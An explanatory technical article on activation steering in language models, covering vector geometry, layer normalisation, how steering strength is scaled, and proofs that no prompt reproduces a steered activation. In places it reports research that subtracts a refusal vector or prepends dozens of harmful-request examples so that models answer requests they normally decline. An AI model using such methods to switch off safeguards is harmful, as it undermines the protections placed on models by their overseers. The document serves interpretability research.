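# Does Adding Steering Vectors Push a Model's Activations Outside Their Natural Distribution?

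## Adding a vector to a model's activations, and what counts as natural

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by editing the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its trained weights. The most common version adds one fixed vector to those numbers at every token. Researchers use it to make a chat model flatter its users less, to change the sentiment of a text, to switch refusals on or off, and to test ideas about how a model stores a concept. Gentle steering usually leaves the writing intact, but strong steering often ruins it. Many papers attribute this to the added vector pushing the model into internal states that never arose in training, where its later layers stop working properly. Researchers have defined both "states that never arose" and "ruined" writing in several ways that do not agree.

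### Activations, the residual stream and layer normalisation

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors change as they pass through the model's layers. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. It has 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model used in early steering work, and 4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's family of open models. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

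Every layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (papers usually write MLP), which works on each token alone. Each of the two computes something from the activation and adds the result back:

x ← x + f(norm(x))

Each layer only adds to the activation, so the activation is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. A vector added at layer 13 stays in the total through every later layer unless one of them adds its opposite. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

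The function norm is layer normalisation. In the form that most recent models use, it divides the activation by the root mean square of its d entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant gᵢ:

norm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

An older form of norm first subtracts the average of the entries. Doubling x leaves norm(x) unchanged, so attention and feed-forward steps respond to an activation's direction. Its length matters indirectly, because adding the same output f changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one.

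### Building a steering vector and adding it

Additive steering replaces each activation x at a chosen layer by

x + αv

where v is the same for every token and α, the steering strength, is a number that the researcher sets. A negative α pushes the other way. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out that adding a constant to a layer's output is the same operation as changing the layer's bias, its built-in constant term. A steered model is therefore an ordinary transformer with one altered constant, and training fitted its later layers to the unaltered one.

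Most studies get v by mean difference. The researcher collects texts that show some property and texts that lack it, runs the model on all of them, records the activation at one layer and one token position, averages within each group, and subtracts:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Pairing each positive text with a negative one that differs only in the property helps, because whatever the two share cancels in the subtraction. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, for example, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) use 256 such pairs, record activations at the last token of the prompt, and scale the difference to length 1 to get v.

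A steering vector can also be the first principal component of the paired differences, which is the direction along which they vary most, or the weights of a classifier trained to tell the two groups apart. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compare these methods in one notation and prove that, for paired activations h₊ and h₋, the mean difference is the single vector v that minimizes the average squared error E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖² when added to every h₋ to approximate its partner h₊. The gradient of this error in v is −2(E[h₊ − h₋] − v), which is zero exactly when v = E[h₊ − h₋].

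The guarantee holds only on average, as Im and Li note, so steering can still miss badly on an unusual pair. It also covers only one full step. With v unscaled and α = 1, the average steered negative activation lands on μ₊, the average of natural positive ones. With α = 5, it lands on μ₊ + 4v, and the theorem doesn't cover the model's behavior there.

Steering strengths are hard to compare across papers because the units differ. Suppose the raw mean difference v has length 8 and a typical activation has length 20. A shift of length 16 then has strength α = 2 with v unscaled, or α = 16 with v scaled to length 1. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) set the strength as a fraction of the average activation length, so the same shift would be 0.8.

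*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart et al., 2023) introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The method pads the shorter prompt to the length of the longer, runs the model on each, subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's at a chosen layer, multiplies the difference by an "injection coefficient", and adds the result near the start of the user's prompt. In a simplified example where activations are single numbers, the token "I" has the value 20 at layer 6, and adding 36 from the prompt "wedding" gives 56. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) replaced the single pair with hundreds of pairs to average out noise. The two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end in different answer letters. This method records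 the activations at the answer letter and adds the vector at every token after the user's prompt. Later work mostly kept this pattern. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes the standard form as a vector scaled to length 1, multiplied by a strength, and added at each token during generation.

### The usual claim about strong steering

Turner and colleagues list as a failure a wedding vector with an injection coefficient of 100, which produced text containing "I don't know what i n the being of it". Panickssery and colleagues capped their multipliers because larger ones made the writing worse. The common explanation is that a larger α moves the activation further along the concept direction, as intended, but also risks moving it off the manifold, the region where natural activations sit. On this account, the later layers produce poor text because they learned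 to handle only that region. Luo and colleagues give this explanation in nearly the same words, and *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also attributes incoherent output to activations that deviate from their natural distribution.

Xu and colleagues state this account as two assumptions. The first is that, for inputs the model handles stably, activations at a given layer lie within a small distance ε of some low-dimensional set M with probability at least 1 − δ. The second is that a "validity" function from 0 to 1 measures how reliably the rest of the model can decode an activation. Under this assumption, validity never rises with distance from M, it falls on average as the steering factor moves away from zero in either direction, and its fall accounts for most of the loss in capability.

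One assumption can hold without the other. Strong steering might move activations far from M without harming the text, or harm the text while activations stay close to M. For example, a vector that pushes every next-token prediction toward weddings could make the text less grammatical and relevant even if each activation, taken alone, looked ordinary. Because raising α both increases the displacement and makes the text worse, a correlation between the two does not show whether one causes the other.

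### Four meanings of "off the natural distribution"

Papers use the phrase, and its near-synonyms "off-manifold" and "out of distribution", for at least four different properties.

An activation is unreachable if no prompt produces exactly that vector, even if some prompt produces one very close to it. Prompts are strings of discrete tokens, so the activations they produce form a countable set of isolated points. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation is almost surely unreachable.

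A steered activation can also be improbable. If natural activations are treated as draws from a distribution, the question is how high the probability density is at the steered point. The answer depends on which natural activations are being considered, so a careful statement names the text, the layer and the token position. Aparin and Gaintseva note that in Llama and Qwen models the first token of a prompt has activation lengths unlike those of later tokens, so a distribution that pools all positions mixes the two populations. Researchers can't observe the density directly. They estimate it by fitting a model to recorded activations, and the estimate depends on that model's assumptions.

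On the manifold reading, natural activations concentrate near a curved surface of few dimensions, and an activation's distance from that surface determines how natural it is. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a shape for questions like "What day is four days after Monday?". They compress each Llama 3.1 8B activation to 64 dimensions, average the activations that share an answer, and fit a smooth curve through the seven averages. The curve forms a ring with the days in order, and steering in a straight line from one day to another cuts across the inside of the ring. The curve is fitted to averages for one kind of question, and it remains a hypothesis that activations in general lie near a comparable surface.

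Finally, the later layers may process the activation abnormally. This is a property of the downstream computation, not of the activation itself, so an activation can lie outside the natural distribution without being processed abnormally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example. If the next weight matrix W sends a vector v to zero, then W(x + v) = Wx, so adding v doesn't change the result of that multiplication, however long v is. The paper calls such divergence harmless, and calls divergence "pernicious" when it activates pathways that natural inputs leave inactive.

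Liu and Chen (2026) make this measurable in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. For each neuron in the later feed-forward layers, they record the range of values (0.1 to 99.9 percentile) on natural prompts that lead to the same output. They then force every neuron back into its range and check how much of the model's decision disappears. They also build hard cases in which each neuron stays within its range and only the combination is unnatural. Both papers are about whether interventions give trustworthy evidence about how a model works, so they count a right answer reached by an abnormal route as a problem, though someone who cares only about the quality of the text might not.

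### A small example

Suppose a model's activations have three coordinates. Natural activations form seven tight clusters, one for each day of the week, evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 in the first two coordinates. The third coordinate is close to zero. Activations scatter randomly around each cluster's center, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in every coordinate. The next layer discards the third coordinate, scales the vector formed by the other two to length 1, and computes its angle. Steering starts at the center of the Monday cluster, (1, 0, 0).

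| Steered activation | Shift from Monday | Probability density | Distance from the circle | What the next layer reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 0, 0) | 0.01, outward | high | 0.01 | Monday's angle |
| (0.90, 0.43, 0) | 0.45, toward Tuesday | very low | 0 | an angle halfway between Monday and Tuesday |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1, along the third coordinate | very low | 1 | Monday's angle |
| (0, 0, 0) | 1, toward the centre | very low | 1 | no angle at all |

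Barring a coincidence, all four points are unreachable, even the first, which is not unnatural in any useful sense. The point between Monday and Tuesday lies exactly on the circle but about nine standard deviations of scatter from the nearest cluster, so it is on the manifold but improbable. The point (1, 0, 1) is twenty standard deviations off the circle, yet the next layer responds to it exactly as it does to Monday.

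The centre is the mean of all the natural activations, so any score based on distance from the mean, such as Mahalanobis distance, rates it as more natural than the activation for Monday. But the centre gives the next layer no information about the day, and a tiny disturbance there determines the angle.

In real models, unlike in this one, a large shift along a coordinate that the next step ignores still shrinks everything else that step reads, because layer normalisation divides by the length of the whole activation.

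An activation can be natural in general but wrong for the text it belongs to, and none of the four meanings covers this case. For example, moving Monday's activation to the centre of Thursday's cluster produces an activation that is probable, lies on the circle and is processed normally, but the model then answers with the wrong day.

### Scoring degraded output

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The perplexity ratio divides the steered model's perplexity on a reference text by the unsteered model's, so a rise from 20 to 30 gives a ratio of 1.5. Aparin and Gaintseva compute it on 200 held-out passages, each at most 512 tokens long, from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia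 articles.

The ratio measures how well the steered model predicts text that it did not write. It can get worse even when steering works, because a model steered toward weddings should predict a neutral encyclopedia passage somewhat less well. Turner and colleagues allow for this by computing the ratio separately on sentences about weddings and on unrelated ones. For generated text they use a different but similarly named score, "disfluency", the perplexity that a second, unsteered model assigns to the steered model's continuation. Repeated phrases are easy to predict, so broken text can still get a good (low) disfluency score.

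A second approach uses another language model to grade the generated text. Luo and colleagues have a judge model score concept expression and fluency separately, on a scale of 0 to 2 in one experiment and 0 to 100 in another. Plotting one score against the other as the steering strength α varies gives a concept–fluency frontier, the best fluency a method reaches at each level of concept expression. This makes it possible to compare two methods at the same level of concept expression, which using the same α for both does not ensure. The scores depend on the judge model and the wording of its instructions.

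Benchmark accuracy measures how well the model retains its knowledge under steering. The usual benchmark is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Aparin and Gaintseva use a fixed subset of 300 questions and take the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. Panickssery and colleagues draw ten questions from each subject, reduce each to two options, and report the average probability of the correct one. Neither procedure requires the model to generate text, so both miss errors that build up over a hundred generated tokens. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that declines in knowledge and fluency scores did not predict the loss of coherence in its experiments, which is a good reason to treat the three kinds of score as measuring different things.

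Xu and colleagues use a score they call utility, which doesn't require generating text. For each question, they prepare two well-formed answers, one expressing the concept and one expressing its opposite, and add the probabilities p₊ and p₋ that the model gives them. Utility is the log-odds of that sum, log[(p₊ + p₋) / (1 − p₊ − p₋)]. It stays the same when steering only moves probability from one answer to the other, and falls when steering moves probability to any other output, whether garbled text or a good third answer.

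## Geometry: what a fixed vector does to an activation's length and direction

The argument that strong steering produces unnatural activations starts with vector arithmetic. In this section the steering vector v has length 1, so the arithmetic needs only three numbers: the length r of an activation x, the steering strength α, and the concept score c, which is the cosine of the angle between x and v.

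### Deriving the new length and direction

Aparin and Gaintseva split x into a part along v and a part perpendicular to it, with u a vector of length 1 in the perpendicular direction:

x = r(c·v + √(1 − c²)·u)

Adding αv changes only the part along v:

x + αv = (rc + α)·v + r√(1 − c²)·u

The two parts are at right angles, so the squares of their lengths add up to the squared length of the whole. Expanding (rc + α)² + r²(1 − c²) and cancelling the r²c² terms gives

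new length = √(r² + 2αrc + α²)

The new concept score is the part along v divided by the new length:

new concept score = (rc + α) / √(r² + 2αrc + α²)

Take an activation of length 100 with a concept score of 0.05, which means it is nearly perpendicular to the steering vector.

| α | Norm ratio | Concept score | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0° |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.15 | 6° |
| 50 | 1.14 | 0.48 | 26° |
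| 100 | 1.45 | 0.72 | 44° |
| 200 | 2.28 | 0.90 | 61° |

When c is near zero, a small shift t = α/r changes an activation's direction much more than its length. The concept score is about c + (1 − c²)t, so it rises almost one for one with t. The norm ratio is about 1 + ct + (1 − c²)t²/2, which stays close to 1 until t is fairly large because c is tiny and the last term is quadratic in t.

Whether a value is unusual depends on the natural spread. Aparin and Gaintseva measured a spread of 11 to 16 percent in the lengths of generated tokens' activations in five of their seven models, so a norm ratio of 1.14 is roughly one standard deviation. For concept scores, randomly oriented vectors in 4,096 dimensions have cosines with v that average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or 0.016, which would put 0.48 about thirty standard deviations out. This overstates how unusual 0.48 is, because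 real activations vary more along a concept direction than random vectors do, but even a spread ten times wider would put it three standard deviations out.

Negative strengths follow the same formulas. At α = −rc, here −5, the concept score is zero and the activation is as short as it can get. Researchers call this edit directional ablation and use it to delete a concept. A more negative α lengthens the activation again. At α = −100, the norm ratio is 1.38 and the concept score is −0.69. A shift can also leave the length unchanged. For example, if an activation has length 100 and a score of −0.3, α = 60 changes only its score, to +0.3.

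Since the perpendicular part never changes, the length that goes with a given final score γ is fixed in advance:

norm ratio = √(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²)

If an activation starts with a cosine similarity of 0.05 to the steering vector, adding enough of the vector to raise the similarity to 0.5 multiplies the activation's norm by 1.15. Raising it to 0.9 multiplies the norm by 2.29, and raising it to 0.99 multiplies it by 7.08. The steering coefficient changes both length and direction, so testing which change causes the damage requires a different operation, such as restoring the original norm after adding the vector.

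### One strength, different tokens

Natural activations vary in length, so the same steering vector affects them differently. At α = 50, an activation with r = 60 and an initial concept score of 0.05 ends up with a norm ratio of 1.33 and a concept score of 0.66, compared with 1.14 and 0.48 for an activation with r = 100 and the same initial score.

Aparin and Gaintseva solve the second formula for the strength that brings a given token to a target score γ:

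α = r(γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

For a target of 0.5, the longer token needs α = 53 and the shorter one needs 32. A token of length 60 that starts at −0.2, pointing somewhat away from the concept, needs 46. A single α chosen to make the average score hit the target still left individual tokens with a wide range of scores.

The first token of a prompt is the extreme case in Llama and Qwen models, because its activation can be far longer than the others. If an activation is ten times as long as the one in the table, α = 50 raises its score from 0.05 to 0.10 and barely changes its length.

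The effect of a fixed vector also depends on the layer. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, plot activation lengths at each layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and find that they grow steeply with depth, so a strength α tuned at one layer is a poor guide to the strength needed at another. They attribute much of the trial and error in choosing α to this growth.

### What later layers receive

Layer normalisation removes the steered activation's length before later layers use it. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all normalise before every attention and feed-forward step. Vu and Nguyen conclude that adding a vector before normalisation amounts to a rotation of less than 180 degrees, in which the activation turns toward v as α grows but never passes it.

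In these models, an activation's abnormal length never reaches the inside of a layer. The simplest version of the usual claim, that later layers fail because they receive activations of abnormal length, therefore can't be right as it stands. Abnormal length acts indirectly, in two ways.

The first is that normalisation shrinks whatever was in the activation before. Writing the steered activation as y and scaling it to length 1 gives

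y/‖y‖ = (r/‖y‖)·(x/r) + (α/‖y‖)·v

The weight on the original content, r/‖y‖, is the inverse of the norm ratio. The original content shrinks to 88% of its usual size at α = 50, 69% at α = 100, and 44% at α = 200, where the steering vector has a weight of 0.88.

This matters because the layers contain fixed thresholds. Suppose a neuron in the next feed-forward step does not respond to v, switches on above 2.5, and normally gets a reading of 3.0 from this token. At α = 100 the reading is 2.07 and the neuron stays off, although the token's own content has not changed. Attention multiplies a reading from one token by a reading from another, so when steering has shifted both tokens, the part of their attention score that comes from the original content of both falls to 0.69 × 0.69, or 48%, of its unsteered value.

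*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a study of single entries that grow to enormous values during training, also starts from the premise that direction matters far more than scale. It further claims that one entry can grow very large without much changing what the next block computes. This seems to conflict with the arithmetic above, because growth in one entry alone changes the activation's direction, and normalisation then shrinks all the other entries. Both can be true if the large entry is still modest next to the activation's total length, or if shrinking the other entries a good deal has little effect on what the layers compute. The second possibility would weaken the case against strong steering.

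The other indirect effect is that the same output from a later layer turns a long residual stream less than a short one. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, describe this as a flaw of unsteered transformers. Normalisation discards the length of each token's stream, so a layer can't make its output larger for a token whose stream is unusually long. It can match its output's size to the stream's length only on average.

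Suppose a later layer adds an output of length 20 at right angles to a stream of length 100, turning it by 11 degrees. Steering at α = 100 lengthens the stream to 145, so the same output turns it by 8 degrees, and at α = 200 by 5 degrees. When we steer late in the model, most of the layers that follow would have changed the stream less even without steering. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measures the size of each layer's output relative to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B and finds a sharp drop near the middle, after which layers change the stream much less, except for the last few.

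Adding v reduces the weight of everything else by the same proportion, so the later outputs keep their usual weight relative to the token's original content. Rescaling the steered activation to its old length would restore the later outputs to full weight, but it would leave the original content at 69% of its usual size. It's hard to predict from the geometry which of these changes would disrupt the model more.

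### Why a multiplier of 1 is a special case

The table treats α as a free number, but an unscaled mean-difference vector has a natural size, because adding it once moves the average negative activation to μ₊. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Representation Surgery* that, among all affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that give the two groups the same mean, shifting the negative group by μ₊ − μ₋ changes its activations least in average squared distance.

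In the worked example, suppose the two means are 20 apart and the activation has length 100. A multiplier of 1 then means α = 20, which gives a norm ratio of 1.03 and a concept score of 0.24. A multiplier of 5 means α = 100, which gives a norm ratio of 1.45 and a concept score of 0.72.

Matching the positive group's mean doesn't guarantee that the shifted activations resemble natural ones, however. The shift moves every negative activation by the same amount, so the group keeps its old shape. Suppose that along some coordinate the negative group has a standard deviation of 3 and the positive group has a standard deviation of 1. A negative activation 6 units from its own group's mean is only two standard deviations away. After the shift, it is 6 units from the positive group's mean, which is six of that group's standard deviations.

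*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) makes the condition explicit: mean-difference steering implicitly assumes that both groups have the same covariance, the matrix that records how widely and in which directions a group spreads. If both groups are Gaussian and their covariances match, a plain shift carries one whole distribution onto the other. If the covariances differ, the right map also has to reshape the group, and Singh and colleagues derive it:

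y = μ₊ + A(x − μ₋), with A = Σ₋^(−1/2) (Σ₋^(1/2) Σ₊ Σ₋^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₋^(−1/2)

Here Σ₋ and Σ₊ are the two covariances. In one dimension, A is the ratio of the standard deviations. In the example this ratio is 1/3, which brings the stray activation back to 2 units from the mean.

Two more assumptions can fail when researchers add the vector to every generated token. The means describe particular tokens, often the last token of a prompt or an answer letter, and the natural averages may be different at other tokens. Many of the generated tokens' activations also don't start at the negative mean.

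Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), uses a coordinate κ for position along the line through the two means, with −1 at the negative mean and +1 at the positive one. Adding the mean difference λ times raises κ by 2λ. A multiplier of 1 therefore moves a token from −1 to +1, a neutral token from 0 to 2, and a token that already expresses the concept from 1 to 3, which is past the positive mean by the full distance between the means. A multiplier of 5 moves even the average negative activation to 9. Braun uses a default multiplier of 1 and sweeps from −1.5 to 1.5, which keeps the average negative activation at or below 2.

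How unusual an overshoot is depends on d′, the distance between the group means in standard deviations along the line. If the groups spread equally, a multiplier λ moves the average negative activation to (λ − 1)d′ standard deviations beyond the positive mean. With λ = 3, that is two standard deviations when the groups overlap heavily (d′ = 1), where a fair amount of ordinary text may sit, and twelve when d′ = 6. Braun finds that steering is more reliable for concepts whose groups are better separated, so the same λ above 1 pushes activations furthest outside the natural spread for the concepts that respond best to steering.

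### Setting the strength relative to something natural

A fixed α is a poor unit for all these reasons, and researchers have replaced it with two kinds of relative strength.

One kind measures the shift against the length of the activation. Luo and colleagues use a fraction of the average length, as described earlier. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses a fraction of each token's own length, replacing x by x + α‖x‖v, and tries values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Its reason is that lengths vary with depth and between model families, so the same absolute shift could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. With this rule r drops out of the formulas:

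norm ratio = √(1 + 2αc + α²), new concept score = (c + α) / √(1 + 2αc + α²)

For c = 0.05, the top of that range multiplies the length of every token's activation by 1.45 and gives a score of 0.72, whatever the original length. The result depends on whether the vector is scaled by the average length or by each token's own length. At a relative strength of 0.5 with an average length of 100, scaling by the average adds 50 units to every token, which gives a token of length 60 a score of 0.66. Scaling by that token's own length adds 30 units and gives a score of 0.48.

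The other kind measures the shift against the gap between the groups. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, take their direction from a classifier trained to separate honest from dishonest responses, or compassionate from dismissive ones. They scale the vector so that α = 1 shifts an activation by the gap between the two group means along that direction. They also test two rules that depend on a token's projection, which is its position along the direction. Both leave the token unchanged if its projection is above the classifier's boundary. If it is below, one rule moves the projection to the positive group's mean plus α of its standard deviations, and the other reflects it across the boundary, fully at α = 1.

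Suppose the negative mean is at 0, the boundary at 10 and the positive mean at 20, and the positive group has a standard deviation of 4. With α = 1 the three rules give these projections:

| Projection before steering | Uniform addition | Move to target | Reflect across boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 24 | 18 |
| 9 | 29 | 24 | 11 |
| 15 | 35 | 15 | 15 |

Uniform addition goes furthest past the positive mean on the token whose activation was already fairly high along the honesty direction. The other two rules can't overshoot this way, but they control only the component along v. An activation can have an ordinary value along v and still be unusual in combination with its other components.

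Converting between length-based and gap-based strength requires measuring the activation's length and the gap between the concept's means. At length 100, a length-based strength of 0.5 is ten gaps for a concept whose means lie 5 apart, but little more than one gap for a concept whose means lie 40 apart. Length-based strength predicts how much of the original content survives normalisation, while gap-based strength is the better guide to whether any natural text would express the concept that strongly.

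### From unusual to harmful

A large enough shift does produce unusual activations. As α grows, every token's concept score approaches 1, and the tokens' activations become more alike. For example, two perpendicular activations of length 100, each with a concept score of 0.05, have a cosine of 0.52 after a shift of 100 and 0.81 after a shift of 200. Training text rarely produces activations that all point mostly in the "wedding" direction. The shift at which activations become unusual has to be measured, because it depends on how widely natural activations spread along v at that layer.

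The geometry alone doesn't establish that the model handles such activations badly. Everything in the table changes smoothly with α, so the table doesn't identify a strength at which the writing should fall apart. If quality holds steady and then collapses, the explanation has to involve what the later layers do with their input, such as how many of their thresholds a reading of 69% fails to reach. The later layers might also compensate, for instance if one of them writes something that partly cancels the vector.

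The vector v also enters the formulas only through c, so a random direction with the same starting cosine gives the same norm ratios, angles and shrinkage as a carefully extracted honesty vector. If harm depended only on length and angle, equal shifts in any direction would do equal harm.

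## Theory: the proof that no prompt produces a steered activation

Proving that no prompt produces a steered activation doesn't require measuring how widely natural activations spread. The proof by Mishra and colleagues sets no minimum size for the steering shift.

### Counting prompts

A model has a finite vocabulary and a finite context window (the longest text it can read at once), so prompts can produce only finitely many activations at a given layer and token position. These activations are isolated points, and nearly all of the space around them is empty.

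If x is a natural activation and v is a fixed steering vector, x + αv moves along a straight line as α varies, so it equals each natural activation for at most one value of α. Since there are finitely many natural activations, only finitely many strengths α can give one. Every other strength, however small or large, gives an activation that no prompt produces.

Counting alone doesn't show that no prompt produces the steered activation at the particular strength a researcher uses. Suppose the researcher builds v from a single pair of prompts, v = x₊ − x₋, and adds it once, unscaled, to the activation of the negative prompt. The result is x₋ + v = x₊, the activation the positive prompt produces. Because the vector comes from the same weights as the activations it modifies, a proof has to rule out coincidences of this kind.

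### Why two prompts almost never share an activation

The tool for ruling them out comes from Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. Injective means that different prompts always give different activations. For two prompts s and s′, let r(s; θ) be the last-token activation of a model with weights θ, and consider the squared distance

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

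The operations in a transformer are real-analytic, meaning that near any point each one equals its Taylor series. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve has no area. So finding one setting of the weights at which the two prompts get different activations is enough to show that they differ at almost every setting.

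If two prompts end in different tokens, it is easy to find parameters that give them different activations. With every layer switched off, the activation is just the last token's embedding vector plus a vector for its position, so the two tokens only need different embedding vectors. If the prompts differ only earlier, one attention head can be set to copy information from the first position where they differ.

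A model's initial weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, so they have zero probability of landing in a set with no volume. Gradient descent also has zero probability of moving them into that set, because each step is a real-analytic map that, except on a negligible set of weights, doesn't collapse a region with volume into one without. The guarantee therefore holds after any finite number of steps. It doesn't cover models built by hand to fail, such as one that uses the same vector for two tokens. von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that gradient clipping and low-precision updates, both common in training, also fall outside this kind of proof.

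Nikolaou and colleagues checked the result on 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two prompts with the same last-token activation in any model or layer they tested. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of activations was 0.129 apart, well above the 0.000001 threshold for counting two activations as identical.

### Three theorems about steered activations

Mishra and colleagues replace one of the two natural activations with a steered one:

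g(θ, v) = ‖r(s′; θ) − (r(s; θ) + αv)‖²

The first theorem covers a steering vector v drawn at random. When v = 0, g equals h, which isn't zero everywhere, so g isn't zero everywhere either, and the probability that a prompt produces the steered activation is zero.

The second theorem covers mean-difference vectors. In this case v is an average of activations, so it depends on the weights θ. Sums and averages of real-analytic functions are real-analytic, so the proof again needs only one setting of the weights without a match. When the two tokens being compared are at different positions, the proof uses weights that make every activation depend only on position. A match then requires all the positive prompts in the contrast set to have one particular length and all the negative prompts to have another. The theorem requires at least two prompts on each side, which excludes the case where a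 single pair happens to have those lengths.

The proof also assumes that prompt lengths vary, and that no token position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Mishra and colleagues say that all practical contrast sets satisfy both assumptions. Taken literally, the second fails for most chat models, because the chat format starts every prompt with the same marker. This looks like a flaw in the wording more than in the result. For example, when two prompts have equal length and end in different tokens, the construction breaks only if all the positive prompts end in one of those tokens and all the negative prompts end in the other. A contrast set whose positive prompts all end in "yes" and whose negative prompts all end in "no" could meet that condition, and would then need a different construction.

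The third theorem covers an adversary who forces a match by setting v to the difference between a natural activation from one prompt and an activation from another. The match almost surely fails at the next token, because the difference between the two runs changes and v is already fixed. The theorem depends on v being the same at every token. A researcher who could choose a new vector for each token could reproduce any prompt's activations.

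### Searching for a prompt that matches

Nikolaou and colleagues also used injectivity to build an algorithm, SipIt, which recovers a prompt from its activations at one layer. An activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so SipIt tries vocabulary tokens in the first position until one produces the observed activation, fixes that token, and moves to the second position. The number of trials is at most the prompt length times the vocabulary size.

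Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on three small chat models: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They used two mean-difference vectors, with ten prompts for each. They subtracted the first, a refusal vector, so that the model would answer requests it normally declines. The second gives the model an "evil" persona. SipIt recovered every prompt from the unsteered activations. On the steered activations, it found no match at the first token for any model or prompt.

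Running many inputs in one batch makes the numbers vary slightly, so deciding what counted as a match took some judgement. Mishra and colleagues counted a token as a match when its distance was roughly ten times smaller than the next-best token's. The failure to find a match at the first token is still strong evidence, because the activation there depends on that token alone, so searching the vocabulary covers every natural activation possible at that position. Only the theorem rules out a match at a later position in a longer prompt.

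They then took the nearest natural token at each position, even though none matched. This usually spelled out the original prompt exactly, and otherwise got a few tokens wrong. The model answered these reconstructed prompts as it does without steering. Raising the steering strength didn't make the steered activations resemble those of other tokens.

The geometry explains why. Let x be the natural activation for the original token and x′ the one for a rival token. Let D be the distance between them, and φ the angle between v (scaled to length 1) and the direction from x to x′. Then

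‖x + αv − x′‖² = α² − 2αD·cos φ + D²

Steering moves the activation x a distance α in the direction v. The result is closer to a rival, meaning another prompt's activation, than to x only if D < 2α·cos φ, where D is the distance from x to the rival and φ is the angle between v and the direction to the rival. Most directions in a space of a thousand dimensions are nearly perpendicular to v, so cos φ is usually small. With α = 20 and cos φ = 0.05, a rival would have to lie within 2 units of x. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that in the worst case, where v points straight at the rival, SipIt still recovers the prompt if the disturbance is shorter than half the distance from x to the closest rival.

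### Prompts that produce the same behaviour

A second experiment allowed the matching prompt to differ in length from the original. Before each test request, Mishra and colleagues placed 1 to 64 harmful requests, each followed by the steered model's answer. With 32 or 64 of these examples, the unsteered Llama model often stopped refusing, as it does when steered. They then compared the activations on the test request and its steered answer between the steered run and the run with examples.

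The two runs were closest with no examples, and adding more examples increased the distance between them, even as their behaviour became more alike. In the other two models, the distance rose only slightly. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the examples and the steering vector work by different mechanisms.

The distances support a weaker conclusion. With no examples, the two runs differ at the steering layer by exactly the added vector. If examples move the natural activation a distance D at an angle φ to v, the same formula shows that it gets closer to the steered activation only if D < 2α·cos φ. Suppose α = 10 and the examples move the activation by 12 units at an angle of 60 degrees to v. The examples have reproduced 6 of the 10 units of steering, but the distance has risen from 10 to 11.1 because they also changed other things, as a long prefix does. Measuring how far each prefix moves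 the activation along v would have separated that movement from the other changes.

In a smaller test, Llama-3.2-1B copied a steered answer word for word when asked to, but its activations at those tokens still didn't match the steered ones. The same text can therefore come from measurably different internal states.

### Unreachable activations and bad writing

Mishra and colleagues asked whether success at steering a model shows that a prompt could do the same, and exact reachability is the right test for that question. It can't explain why strong steering ruins text, because steered activations are unreachable by any prompt at almost every strength, including strengths too small to ruin the text.

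The theorem treats multipliers of 1 and 2 alike, but Mishra and colleagues got different results from them. With the persona vector at a multiplier of 1, the Llama model's answers were coherent. When asked how to get ahead in a career, for example, it advised the user not to waste time on mediocre people. At a multiplier of 2, the Llama and Gemma models produced what Mishra and colleagues call "garbage", so they used 1 for those two models and 2 for Qwen. They judged the output by reading it, without a fluency score, but the contrast is large.

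Reachability also fails in the other direction, because it counts activations from meaningless prompts as natural. The theorem treats every string of tokens as a prompt, even though the model is unlikely to have met anything like a meaningless string in training. Nikolaou and colleagues included random token sequences among the 100 prompts they used to test SipIt on GPT-2 Small, and SipIt recovered those as well.

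### Rounding and near misses

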